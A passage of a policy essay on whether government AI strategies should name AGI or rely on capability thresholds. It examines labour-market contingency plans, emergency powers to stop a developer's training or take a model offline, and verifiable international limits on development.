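A strategy can name AGI without containing anything that a strategy based on capability thresholds would leave out. The British strategy of 2021 named AGI, but none of its actions mentioned it. The difference between the two kinds of strategy is clearer for specific measures that a government might take.

| Measure | What would start it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
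| Labour-market contingency plan | A sharp rise in unemployment | Neither the word nor a capability trigger to start, but the idea of AGI to design it |
| Emergency powers over a developer | A dangerous test result or an incident | A capability trigger before an incident, and neither after one |
| International limits on development | A line that other countries can check | A capability or compute trigger |

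The labour-market plan makes the best case for discussing AGI. Suppose AI replaces 200,000 bookkeepers and payroll clerks in a year. If other office jobs remain, the government can retrain them for €10,000 each, or €2 billion in total, and most should find work. But if the same AI can also do most other office jobs cheaply, retraining would prepare people for work that is about to disappear. Say that 2 million people eventually lose their jobs, and that each used to pay €10,000 a year in tax and now needs €15,000 a year in support. The annual cost to the government would be:

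2 million × (€10,000 + €15,000) = €50 billion

The unemployment figures for the first year would be identical in both cases. Officials could use them to trigger emergency payments, but to decide whether to spend money on retraining or prepare new taxes, they would need to know how much of the remaining work AI can do. A threshold for hacking ability or training compute doesn't measure this, so a strategy built only on such thresholds would probably lack a plan for the second case. Negele and colleagues ask how governments would replace lost taxes on labour, and how democracy would hold up if citizens' work mattered less to the economy. Those questions become urgent only if AI can do a very large share of all work. A labour ministry could still avoid the word AGI by writing about "AI that can do most office work for less than a worker's wage".

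Emergency powers would let a government order a developer to stop training a model or take it offline. An opinion piece published by ArcaMax argues that legislators should prepare this authority in advance, whether the crisis begins with a cyberattack, a biological weapon or something unforeseen. It criticizes the 15 days that Californian companies have to report an AI catastrophe and says no government body has the power to do anything about one. The second claim is probably too sweeping, since governments can usually ask a court for an order, but the order could come too late.

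AGI would be a poor trigger for these emergency powers. As British government scientists argued in 2023, a system can be dangerous without being AGI, and an AGI that only did bookkeeping would not be an emergency. An attack already under way is reason enough to act, but to act earlier, a government needs a trigger based on what AI can do. Negele and colleagues suggest some for faster decision-making in general, including AI that can work alone on month-long tasks and credible demonstrations that a model could be misused to cause a catastrophe. The second would suit emergency powers better, because long independent work isn't dangerous in itself.

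Stopping a training run mainly hurts the developer, but switching off a model that hospitals, banks and power companies all use could cause a second emergency. A government should therefore be able to use its powers before a model is released, and the model's users should have a backup once it is released.

Countries without leading developers would gain no power over foreign laboratories by mentioning AGI in their strategies. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines frontier AI to include models still under development, but Bertuzzi (2026) reported for Euronews that the plan consists mostly of recommendations and depends on negotiating early access to American models.

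Whether an international agreement needs to mention AGI depends on what the agreement does. The testing and early-warning work that von der Leyen promised doesn't need to mention AGI or set a capability trigger, because scientists can share results without agreeing on where the danger begins. A treaty that limits development does need a threshold, and countries that distrust each other must be able to verify that it hasn't been crossed. Negele and colleagues suggest that Europe could contribute verification tools built into hardware, which would suit a limit on computing power better than a limit on "AGI". The term would cause particular trouble between the United States and China, because *tongyong* AI is ambiguous and the American government has adopted new vocabulary.

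Diplomats who disagree about AGI could still begin with what they want to protect. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) propose two conditions for benefiting from AI, neither of which depends on AI reaching a particular level of ability. People must keep meaningful control over their lives, and rival powers must remain stable enough to make that possible.

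A government still has to decide what kind of agreement it wants before the talks begin. Negele and colleagues list several possibilities, including a worldwide pause beyond certain risk thresholds, a single international AGI project and support for an American attempt to get ahead of everyone else. A foreign ministry can't choose sensibly among these without considering how AGI would affect the balance of power. It may prefer to keep its conclusions secret, but the ministries responsible for jobs, taxes and schools would then have to plan without them.
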